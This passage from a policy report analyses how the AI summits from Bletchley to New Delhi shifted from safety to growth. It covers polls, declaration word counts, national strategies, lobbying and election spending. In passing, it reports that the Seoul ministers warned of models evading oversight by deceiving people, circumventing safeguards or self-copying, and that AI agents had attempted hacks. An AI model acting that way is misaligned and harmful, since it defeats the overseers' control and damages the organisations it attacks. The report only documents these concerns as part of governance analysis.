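Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety. That claim is too strong for India and China, where safety's lead is not statistically significant in their main analysis, which weights the samples to match the population. Without the weights, the lead is significant in both countries but still small. India's government therefore differed less from its public when it put growth first in Delhi than a British or German government would have.

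The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable, and among those who expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. Talk of growth might weaken the preference for safety if it made people see AI as less risky, but Lundgren and Tallberg gave everyone the same balanced introduction, so they did not test this.

The wording probably favored the safety proposals. "People's safety" sounds more concrete than "technological innovation", though the introduction to each area described benefits as well as risks. People may also think the purpose of regulation is safety and expect innovation to come from elsewhere, in which case they would choose the safety proposal even if they cared more about growth. When people rated the proposals separately, a safety aim raised ratings by only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, and the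 innovation proposals still scored above the midpoint.

### Polls and the cost of safety

American polls that describe a trade-off mostly agree with the conjoint result. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In June, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found 62 percent support in Germany and 64 percent in Spain for much stricter oversight of commercial AI research.

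Some of the polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned the March 2026 poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026, Semafor). Responses also depend on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative came with safeguards.

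Americans also care about U.S. leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a different scale and found less enthusiasm, with 43 percent calling it extremely or very important and 22 percent calling it not too or not at all important. A president can cite these results in support of a growth agenda, but they don't measure what voters would give up for it.

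Voters also give nothing up by telling a pollster that they prefer safety. Battiston and colleagues took the rarer step of measuring what people do, by offering participants real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Of those signers, 12 percent chose the optimistic petition, so the few people who cared enough to act were mostly not asking for faster growth.

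### Why policy can favour growth when voters favour safety

A government can disregard a preference that doesn't affect how people vote. Battiston and colleagues found that reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. They also found that political messages about AI drew opinions closer together. They suggest this convergence is why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have mostly left AI alone.

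That could be changing in the United States. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's position and party. Candidates were more popular when they supported liability for AI companies that harm children, and less popular when they supported limits on state regulation. Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

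Policymakers may also have different preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with respondents who had none of these. Safety's lead was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the elite group is only a proxy for policymakers, but officials probably resemble it more than they resemble the average citizen.

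Growth also brings political credit sooner. A minister can announce a data centre this year and open it before the next election, but gets little credit for preventing an accident. Companies that want investment and lighter rules employ full-time lobbyists, while the public's preference for safety is widely shared but weakly organised. A government could therefore favour growth even if nobody had become less worried about AI.

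## What the summit texts and national strategies say

Critics and hosts agree that the summits' language changed. Governments wrote very little about risk in the Paris declaration and did not use the word in the New Delhi one. But the Delhi endorsers promised hardly anything about growth either, so growth did not simply take safety's place in the texts.

### Counting the words

The table below covers the main declaration from each summit. The Bletchley text comes from the UK government, the Seoul text from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris text from the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The counts exclude titles, section headings and lists of signatories. A hyphenated term counts as one word,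 and "risk-based" counts as a use of "risk". Figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 797 | 891 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 (2.6) | 1 (1.5) | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) |
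| "adoption" of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (5.6) |
| "growth" | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.1) |

The New Delhi text never uses "risk" or "safety", and its length doesn't explain why. At Bletchley's rates, its 891 words would include about 14 uses of "risk" and nine of "safety". CEPA also noticed that both words were missing. "Voluntary" is slightly more common in the New Delhi text than "safety" was in Bletchley's.

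The counts are a small test of the broadening account. If that account held for the declarations, safety's share of the words would have fallen while the number of mentions held steady, but both fell. The Delhi declaration could also have included 244 more words on safety without being longer than Bletchley's.

The summits' turn toward growth shows up in the word "adoption". The Delhi declaration uses it five times for the spread of AI, and none of the earlier declarations uses it in that sense. A count of the word "growth" alone would miss the change, since it appears twice in the Bletchley declaration and once in Delhi's. Results like these depend heavily on which words are counted, which is a good reason to read the passages as well.

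The drop in uses of "risk" between the Bletchley and Seoul declarations is also misleading. The day after the leaders issued the Seoul declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a separate statement of about 1,770 words. It uses "risk" 22 times (12.4 per 1,000 words) and "safety" 20 times (11.3 per 1,000), including once in "social safety nets". The leaders had left most of the detail about risk to their ministers. The real drop in this language therefore came between May 2024 and February 2025, when France was preparing the Paris summit.

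### Why Sunil Abraham's counts are higher

A similar table by Sunil Abraham shows a much steeper fall. Abraham counted "safety" and "safe" together and found 82 uses at Bletchley, 38 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in Delhi. The declarations alone contain 15, 12, 6 and 0. For "risk", Abraham counted 57, 26, 1 and 0 uses, while the declarations contain 18, 4, 1 and 0.

The two sets of figures agree exactly for Paris and Delhi, so Abraham probably counted one declaration for each of those summits and several documents for each of the earlier ones. Abraham's page lists three documents for Seoul: the leaders' declaration, its annex on safety science, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The declaration and annex together contain 27 uses of "safety" or "safe" and 5 of "risk". The other 11 uses of "safety" or "safe" and 21 of "risk" would have to come from the company commitments, which is plausible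 for a document about risk thresholds. For Bletchley, Abraham may have included papers such as the chair's summary from the UK government, though the page lists only the declaration.

Both counts show a decline, but its size depends on which documents are counted. Abraham's figures imply a 93 percent fall in "safety" and "safe" from Bletchley to Paris. Comparing only the two declarations gives a fall of 60 percent, or 43 percent after allowing for the Paris text's shorter length. Larger sets of documents are still useful, because a government that publishes many papers on safety is probably paying more attention to it, but the count has to include the same kinds of papers for every summit.

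### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern, and said the danger was hard to judge because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They also said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

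The ministers in Seoul were more specific, recognising that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw a similar danger in models that evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They accepted that governments had a role in promoting outside evaluations of such models, and planned to work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. India agreed to this text, but the declaration of the summit it hosted 21 months later mentioned none of these dangers.

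The Paris declaration has one 69-word paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. Parmy Olson wrote in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that readers had to squint to find anything about safety.

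However, the Paris text covers some harms that the earlier declarations treated lightly or left out. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also wanted to avoid market concentration. Someone more worried about unemployment than biological weapons could reasonably see Paris as an improvement, at least on paper.

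In the Delhi declaration, "Secure and Trusted AI" is one of seven themes and gets 102 words, about 11 percent of the text, which is close to the one-seventh it would get in an equal split. The endorsers recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt to their own needs. They did not name any dangers or say who was responsible for preventing them.

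The summits' wording on risk softened between Bletchley and Delhi. At Bletchley, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. The wording is similar enough that the Delhi drafters may have started from the Bletchley sentence, replaced "risks" with "security aspects", and removed the urgency.

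The change did not lead to more attention to the everyday harms that campaigners had accused the Bletchley organisers of neglecting. The Bletchley declaration listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability among the matters governments needed to address, but none of those words appears in the Delhi text. The Delhi text does encourage energy-efficient systems and retraining for workers, which could reduce some harm from AI's resource use and from job losses.

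The Delhi endorsers "take note of" six initiatives, including a charter on wider access to AI and a platform for spreading successful uses of it, but do not undertake to join or fund any of them. They therefore did not exchange safety promises for growth promises. The Bletchley participants used a firmer verb, "resolve", four times. None of the four declarations is legally binding, so the ten uses of "voluntary" in the Delhi text did not release anyone from an obligation and mainly reassured governments that were wary of taking one on.

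### A text settled before leaders met

The leaders in Delhi did not negotiate the text on security. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February, contains a draft of the declaration marked "revised". The draft's paragraphs on "Secure and Trusted AI" match the final version word for word.

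The edits elsewhere only corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", and removed a blank space for the number of countries. Nothing of substance changed between 10 February and the leaders' meeting nine days later.

The speeches, crowds and company executives on stage in Delhi therefore cannot have shaped the wording, although companies or governments could have influenced it earlier. Evidence of lobbying would have to come from the weeks and months before the draft, when officials were exchanging versions. The Council paper does not show who chose the wording or whether an earlier draft had more on safety.

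### Defences of the Delhi wording

A defender of the Delhi text could answer that "secure" is used there to mean "safe". The name of the working group behind that part of the agenda gives this some support. According to Sunil Abraham, the working group on *Safe* and Trusted AI met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. The corresponding part of the declaration is called "*Secure* and Trusted AI". The subject evidently stayed on the agenda under a slightly different name, though the change also suggests that somebody wanted to avoid the word "safe".

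But security is a narrower idea than safety. It usually means protection against an attacker, such as a hacker or someone trying to build weapons. The word doesn't fit well for a model that deceives its own operators, or for a hiring system that treats women unfairly with no attacker involved. Replacing "safety" with "security" also leaves most of the decline unexplained, since "secure" and "security" appear only three times in total in the Delhi text. The drafters could also have named specific threats to security, as the Seoul ministers did, without using the word "safety".

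A better defence is that a text for roughly 90 governments has to contain less than one for 28. The Delhi endorsers included the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and any of them could have refused to join. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. It also suggests that the American endorsement may reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. On this view, India used soft language to get American support.

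The number of signatories alone can't explain this, though. The United States and China both accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, so even rivals could agree on strong language then. The Paris text contained little on safety, yet the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign it. A change in what particular governments would accept seems more important, which fits the common-cause account.

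The Carnegie Endowment likewise describes the change since Bletchley as a broadening. The organisers could also point to the work around the declaration. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired the safety working group with Brazil and Japan, and the group held a public conference on AI safety and risk alongside its Chennai meeting. The group did more than the 102 words of the declaration suggest, but the main product that governments recognised was the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools. These tools can prevent harm if developers use them, so the number of users will matter more than the collection's place in the declaration.

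AI Safety Connect, the dialogue group that Nicolas Miailhe co-founded, held the largest safety gathering in Delhi that week for which attendance figures are available. The event took place outside the official negotiations and brought together about 250 people for nine panel sessions, workshops and demonstrations of testing tools, according to Asianet Newsable. The Dutch prime minister, the director of the European AI Office and Yoshua Bengio spoke, and representatives of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon joined panels. The group planned two more sessions, one of them a ministerial-level panel during the main summit.

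This one event was larger than the whole Bletchley summit, which supports the claim that the amount of safety discussion did not shrink. But its attendance was less than 1 percent of the 35,000 delegates in Delhi, and its participants had no joint text to negotiate for their governments. Cyrus Hodes, another co-founder, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of such meetings, and the organisers feared it was disappearing from their agendas too.

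### Safety returns outside the summit series

Within months, some leaders were again discussing the dangers of advanced AI. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Emmanuel Macron urged rich democracies to work together to regulate the most advanced systems, according to an Associated Press report (WGAU Radio, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum on guardrails and said governments should not leave safety to technology companies.

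On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads, researchers and others in Paris and online. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan among the first national endorsers and Microsoft among the companies.

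The Paris Call is far more concrete about risk than the Delhi declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of it:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models. They will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems.
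- The signatories will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and create ways to shut them down.
- Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

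In NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron summed up the aims as better independent and public assessment of risk, better sharing of alerts, and making developers accountable. He had used the 2025 summit to promote investment in French AI, so a leader who puts growth first at one meeting can evidently organise a safety agreement at another.

Canada's government also pursued growth and safety together. Global News reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which signed the same text as the government. This suggests that economic enthusiasm doesn't necessarily drive out talk of danger. However, a government that has invested in a developer may be reluctant to publish a damaging test result or insist on a shutdown.

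The signatories presented safety partly as a condition for growth. BetaKit quotes their aim of creating the foundations for "safe adoption", wording that would also have fitted the Delhi summit. BetaKit links the new urgency about safety to AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack companies and governments. If that is right, harmful incidents did more to bring safety back onto the agenda than any change in the summit programme, much as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

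The agreement is still weak. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. BetaKit found no clear way to enforce it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended, ABC Color reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the agreement contained what was needed but would not work without regulators to follow it up.

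The Paris Call supports the view that safety language moved elsewhere better than the view that the texts broadened. The language reappeared at a separate meeting, among governments that wanted it, and with far fewer signatories. The Paris Call's authority is hard to compare with the Delhi declaration's. A promise from OpenAI to admit independent testers could prevent more harm than a vague sentence that 90 governments endorse, but only if OpenAI keeps the promise and the testers can report what they find.

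The UN has since tried to bring in more countries. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline falls about five months after the Geneva summit, so countries could use that meeting to prepare the framework. So far this is a request, and Guterres cannot compel governments to agree.

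### What governments write in their own strategies

National AI strategies are a useful check on the declarations because a government can write one without the consent of 90 others. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. They coded 74 documents from 2017 to 2025, including some updates of earlier strategies, and excluded strategies that were not public or not in English. They recorded whether each document contained a given aim, method or principle.

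| What the strategy contains | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader, as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Nearly every government endorsed ethical AI in its national strategy, so economic ambition has not removed protective language from these documents. It is much less clear that the language led to action. Fewer than 30 strategies focused on laws and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without the measures to put it into practice.

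Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found a similar gap. In the most coherent strategies, governments matched their economic aims with funding for innovation, but a common weakness was the lack of suitable regulation to match their ethical aims. This evidence is thinner because the sample was small and the paper gives its size only as "15-20" strategies. Still, both studies suggest that governments had planned how to fund growth in more detail than how to enforce protections.

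Faveri and Bhasin scored each item 1 if it was present and 0 if it was not, so a strategy with one sentence on privacy scores the same as one with a whole chapter. Their figures show how many governments mentioned a protection, but not how much they cared about it or spent on it. The low figure for national security may be misleading, since many governments deal with military AI in separate defence strategies.

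A trend is harder to establish. Faveri and Bhasin report that strategies grew more alike in their economic aims, especially after 2020, and that two technical principles, explainability and reliability, also became more common. But they plotted raw totals by year, and the number of strategies in the sample ranged from 3 for 2017 to 18 for 2019, so a peak in 2019 may only mean that many governments published that year. They acknowledge that percentages would be unreliable too, because a single document can change the result for a year with few strategies.

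The study did not count AI safety as a separate item, and suggests adding it to future studies. It observes that governments updating their strategies have given more weight to safety frameworks, as well as to computing power, data and talent. This is a general observation and not one of the study's counts, but it is some evidence against crowding out, which should leave newer strategies with less about safety than older ones.

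Of the 74 strategies, 51 appeared by the end of 2022, before the first summit, and leadership and national capacity were already prominent goals then. The Paris and Delhi summits therefore cannot be why those governments put growth first. Bletchley was the exception in focusing on danger, since the attending governments' own plans were mostly about opportunity. The later summits moved closer to what those governments had been writing in their national strategies since 2017.

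## Who attends, who lobbies and what companies ask for

Many governments were planning for growth years before the summits, so companies may not have had to persuade them. This makes it harder to defend the first step in the critics' argument, that commercial pressure led the summits to focus on growth. Companies became more prominent at the summits and brought large investment pledges to the last two, but they don't all want the same rules. In the American elections of 2026, a group that got half its donations from the AI developer Anthropic appears to have outspent the industry's main campaign against strict regulation.

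### Who took part

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley has 46 academic and civil-society bodies, from the Royal Society to the Algorithmic Justice League, and 40 companies and industry groups. Half of those companies and groups had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). UKTN also reported that the organisers had planned to divide the places roughly among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society.

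The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 participants from industry and 9 from academia and civil society. Industry's share of the two groups combined rose from 47 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in 2024. These figures count organisations, and a company could send more people than a university. The categories are also inconsistent, since Britain listed the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, with the academics in 2023 and with the companies in 2024.

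Industry can evidently dominate a summit's guest list while safety stays on the agenda. A researcher at IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, noted that civil society had minimal representation in Seoul and that companies sent legal representatives instead of chief executives. Yet ministers there described dangerous capabilities in more detail than at Bletchley, and companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Corporate presence may still affect which safety measures a meeting produces, and the companies' promises in Seoul were voluntary.

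The Paris summit was much larger. On the first day, officials, companies, researchers, artists and journalists met in a single forum, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The second day included a Business Day for companies and investors at Station F, a start-up campus. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says the summit's size made consensus harder but helped France attract investment.

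The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says organisers have consistently kept the second day of the summits for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. If so, companies already had privileged access when the summits were about safety, before Paris.

The best evidence for Delhi is the programme. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) analysed its 793 public events before the summit opened. Government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 percent. The remaining quarter, roughly 200 events, is still far more than the whole programme at Bletchley. But Gupta, founder of the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, objected mainly to unequal access to the heads of government. Company heads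 had a CEO roundtable and a leaders' plenary, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable.

Others made the same complaint after the summit. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science policy director, criticised the summit for excluding civil society groups from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the chief executives of the big technology companies attended. Nelson said this on a panel held in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

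Nadesalingam writes in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that about 150 academics attended, compared with "many hundreds" from industry. The article gives no source for either figure, and 150 seems low for an event where the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported more than 3,250 speakers and panelists.

According to iPress, the speakers expected on the main stage included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. Mensch's keynote shows why a company's policy advice is hard to separate from its interests. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mensch argued every government and hospital needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" of the AI it uses. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a real risk, and Mistral sells an alternative to the American suppliers.

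Corporate participation is also heavy outside this series. Alanoca and Okolo note that almost half the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, which a UN agency runs, came from technology companies.

### Private pledges and public money

The investment announcements show how much governments hoped to gain from AI companies. But most of the money was private, and an investment firm's spending on a data centre doesn't directly reduce a safety institute's budget, as public spending could.

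The French figures below come from President Macron's speech, published by Vie publique, and the European ones from Ursula von der Leyen's speech, published by Astrid. The Indian totals come from ANI's *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). The number of chips comes from The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India*.

| Announcement | Headline sum | Private capital | Public money |
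|---|---|---|---|
| France, in Paris | €109 billion | All of it, according to Macron | None in this total |
| EU's InvestAI, in Paris | €200 billion | €150 billion | €50 billion |
| India, in Delhi | Over $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital and deep tech | Mostly company pledges | 20,000 more state-provided AI chips, with no price given |

Two investors could supply up to 64 percent of the French total. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned to invest €20 billion and the United Arab Emirates up to €50 billion, according to a Reuters list by Stargardter. The Emirati money may not really be "private". Some of the rest had been announced before or was still tentative. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion the previous May, at France's annual investment event, and Fluidstack's first €10 billion for a supercomputer depended on a memorandum of understanding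 with the French government.

France has since attracted similar sums. CoStar reports that Japan's SoftBank announced €75 billion for French data centres and that Brookfield raised its total to as much as €30 billion. An AI summit is evidently not the only way to attract this money, so the summit's focus on growth can't account for all the pledges made in Paris.

The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a planned €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, in which public money from the EU would reduce the risk for other investors. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research. Moving money from a research programme to a gigafactory leaves less for other work, which could include safety research. The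 Commission did not say which projects would lose money, so crowding out is possible here but not yet documented.

The Delhi total is harder to interpret. India's IT minister expected more than $200 billion over two years, according to Nolan. But two Indian conglomerates alone pledged $210 billion over much longer periods, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If they spread their spending evenly, only about $50 billion would arrive in the first two years. Microsoft's headline figure of $50 billion covers the whole global south until 2030.

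These sums may put commercial pressure on governments without any lobbying. A minister who fears that strict rules will send a data centre to another country may soften them before any company asks. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. It is hard to test because it leaves no letters or meetings in the public record, and because a minister may want the jobs and tax revenue anyway. Britain, which started the series with a summit on safety, sent a delegation to Delhi to promote itself as a place for talent and investment, iPress reports, which fits either explanation.

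### How capture can work without bribery

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the industry it is supposed to control, because each rule matters more to the companies than to any individual citizen. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that, on this view, such regulatory capture is predictable and need not involve corruption.

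Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI companies $100 million a year each and prevent $3 of harm a year to each of 300 million people. The rule would be worth having, since it would prevent $900 million of harm a year at a cost of $500 million. But each company could spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat the rule and still save money, while few citizens would give up an afternoon to defend a rule that saves them $3 a year.

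Companies can use that advantage to influence which questions governments discuss. If ministers spend a session on permits for data centres, they may not discuss testing, even if nobody has argued against it. Carvão and colleagues describe how American politicians present AI as a winner-takes-all race, in which caution can look unpatriotic. Companies can also argue openly for the rules they want through lobbying, consultations and election campaigns.

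Control of information is harder to observe. Developers know more about their models than regulators do and can choose which test results to publish. They can also overwhelm an agency with technical material, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture.

Funding gives companies some influence over independent experts too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research arguing that AI companies, like tobacco and fossil fuel companies before them, shape science by paying for academic work and sponsoring events. AI companies also control much of the data and computing power that researchers need. A scientist who depends on these companies can report every result honestly and still avoid questions that a sponsor would not want to fund.

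*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, uses interviews to study regulatory capture. Interviews can uncover tactics that leave no public record, but they can't measure how often those tactics change a rule. People who work in AI policy may also notice successful lobbying more than failed lobbying.

AI companies also hire former ministers, whose contacts could help them reach current ones. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former British finance minister George Osborne is a managing director at OpenAI, according to iPress. But Sunak is a weak example for the critics' argument, because he put safety at the centre of the first summit.

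### What companies tell American regulators

Public comments offer a rare chance to compare what companies and others tell regulators. American agencies must generally invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. They chose only cases where the government later responded, for instance with a report or guidance.

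The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and unusable files. Most of the short submissions came from individuals, so the results reflect organised groups more than ordinary citizens. A language model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers compared the results with documents they had coded by hand. About one in five of the extracted citations did not match the hand-coded ones. That would distort the comparison between groups only if the model made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

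The table shows how many sources each group cited in a comment of typical length, calculated from the study's estimates. The last two columns compare each group's counts of research articles and legal sources with those in business comments.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times | 1.2 times* |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
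| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | 2.8 times* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times* | 3.3 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

\* Not a statistically significant difference from businesses.

Businesses cited less than half as many sources as universities or civil society groups did in comments of the same length, and relied mostly on websites. They cited less research than others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical literature. Tran and colleagues conclude that the idea that companies can capture regulators through information in public comments alone has little support. They also point out that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy while supplying less evidence themselves.

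The companies' comments alone understate how much evidence the industry as a whole supplies. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and use its own comment to describe its experience.

The researchers also found that 56 percent of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once. Just 38 commenters produced 55 percent of the self-citations, and they came from both inside and outside industry: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

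When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. But that figure rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. In the same data, 40 percent of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses.

The study is good evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators by submitting more research than anyone else, but much weaker evidence against other forms of capture. It would not count unpublished tests that a company described without a citation, and it could not detect damaging results that a company withheld. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure how the citations affected regulators, partly because many of the consultations had not led to a rule. They note that companies have an enormous advantage over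 other groups in the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress.

### Election spending

The AI industry is divided over regulation and funds both sides in US elections. Leading the Future, a network that favours light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who want more oversight of AI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

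| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled | 10 (59%) |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The groups that want stronger safeguards were also ahead in CNBC's count of official filings up to 20 October, as relayed by UA.News, by about $39 million to $34 million. The crypto industry's Fairshake committee spent much more than either side, at $166 million.

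Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not show that its money worked better. A donor who backs likely winners will have a good record even if the donations change no votes. The donor may still benefit, because members of Congress tend to take calls from people who helped them.

The most expensive contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 35 percent to 39. This single result establishes little about the effect of the money. The side that spent less won, so spending alone did not decide the race, though $8 million could have shifted a four-point margin. The campaign may also have discouraged other legislators from regulating AI,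 and election results would not show that influence.

Leading the Future's spending was unsuccessful elsewhere. Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado. But voters had become more worried about AI during the year because of opposition to data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks, and that worry may have helped those candidates more than the money did.

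Leading the Future started six months after the Paris summit, so it played no part in that summit's turn to growth, and the summits' language had largely changed before it began. Its money could still affect what the new Congress does about AI.

### Why access and spending don't prove influence

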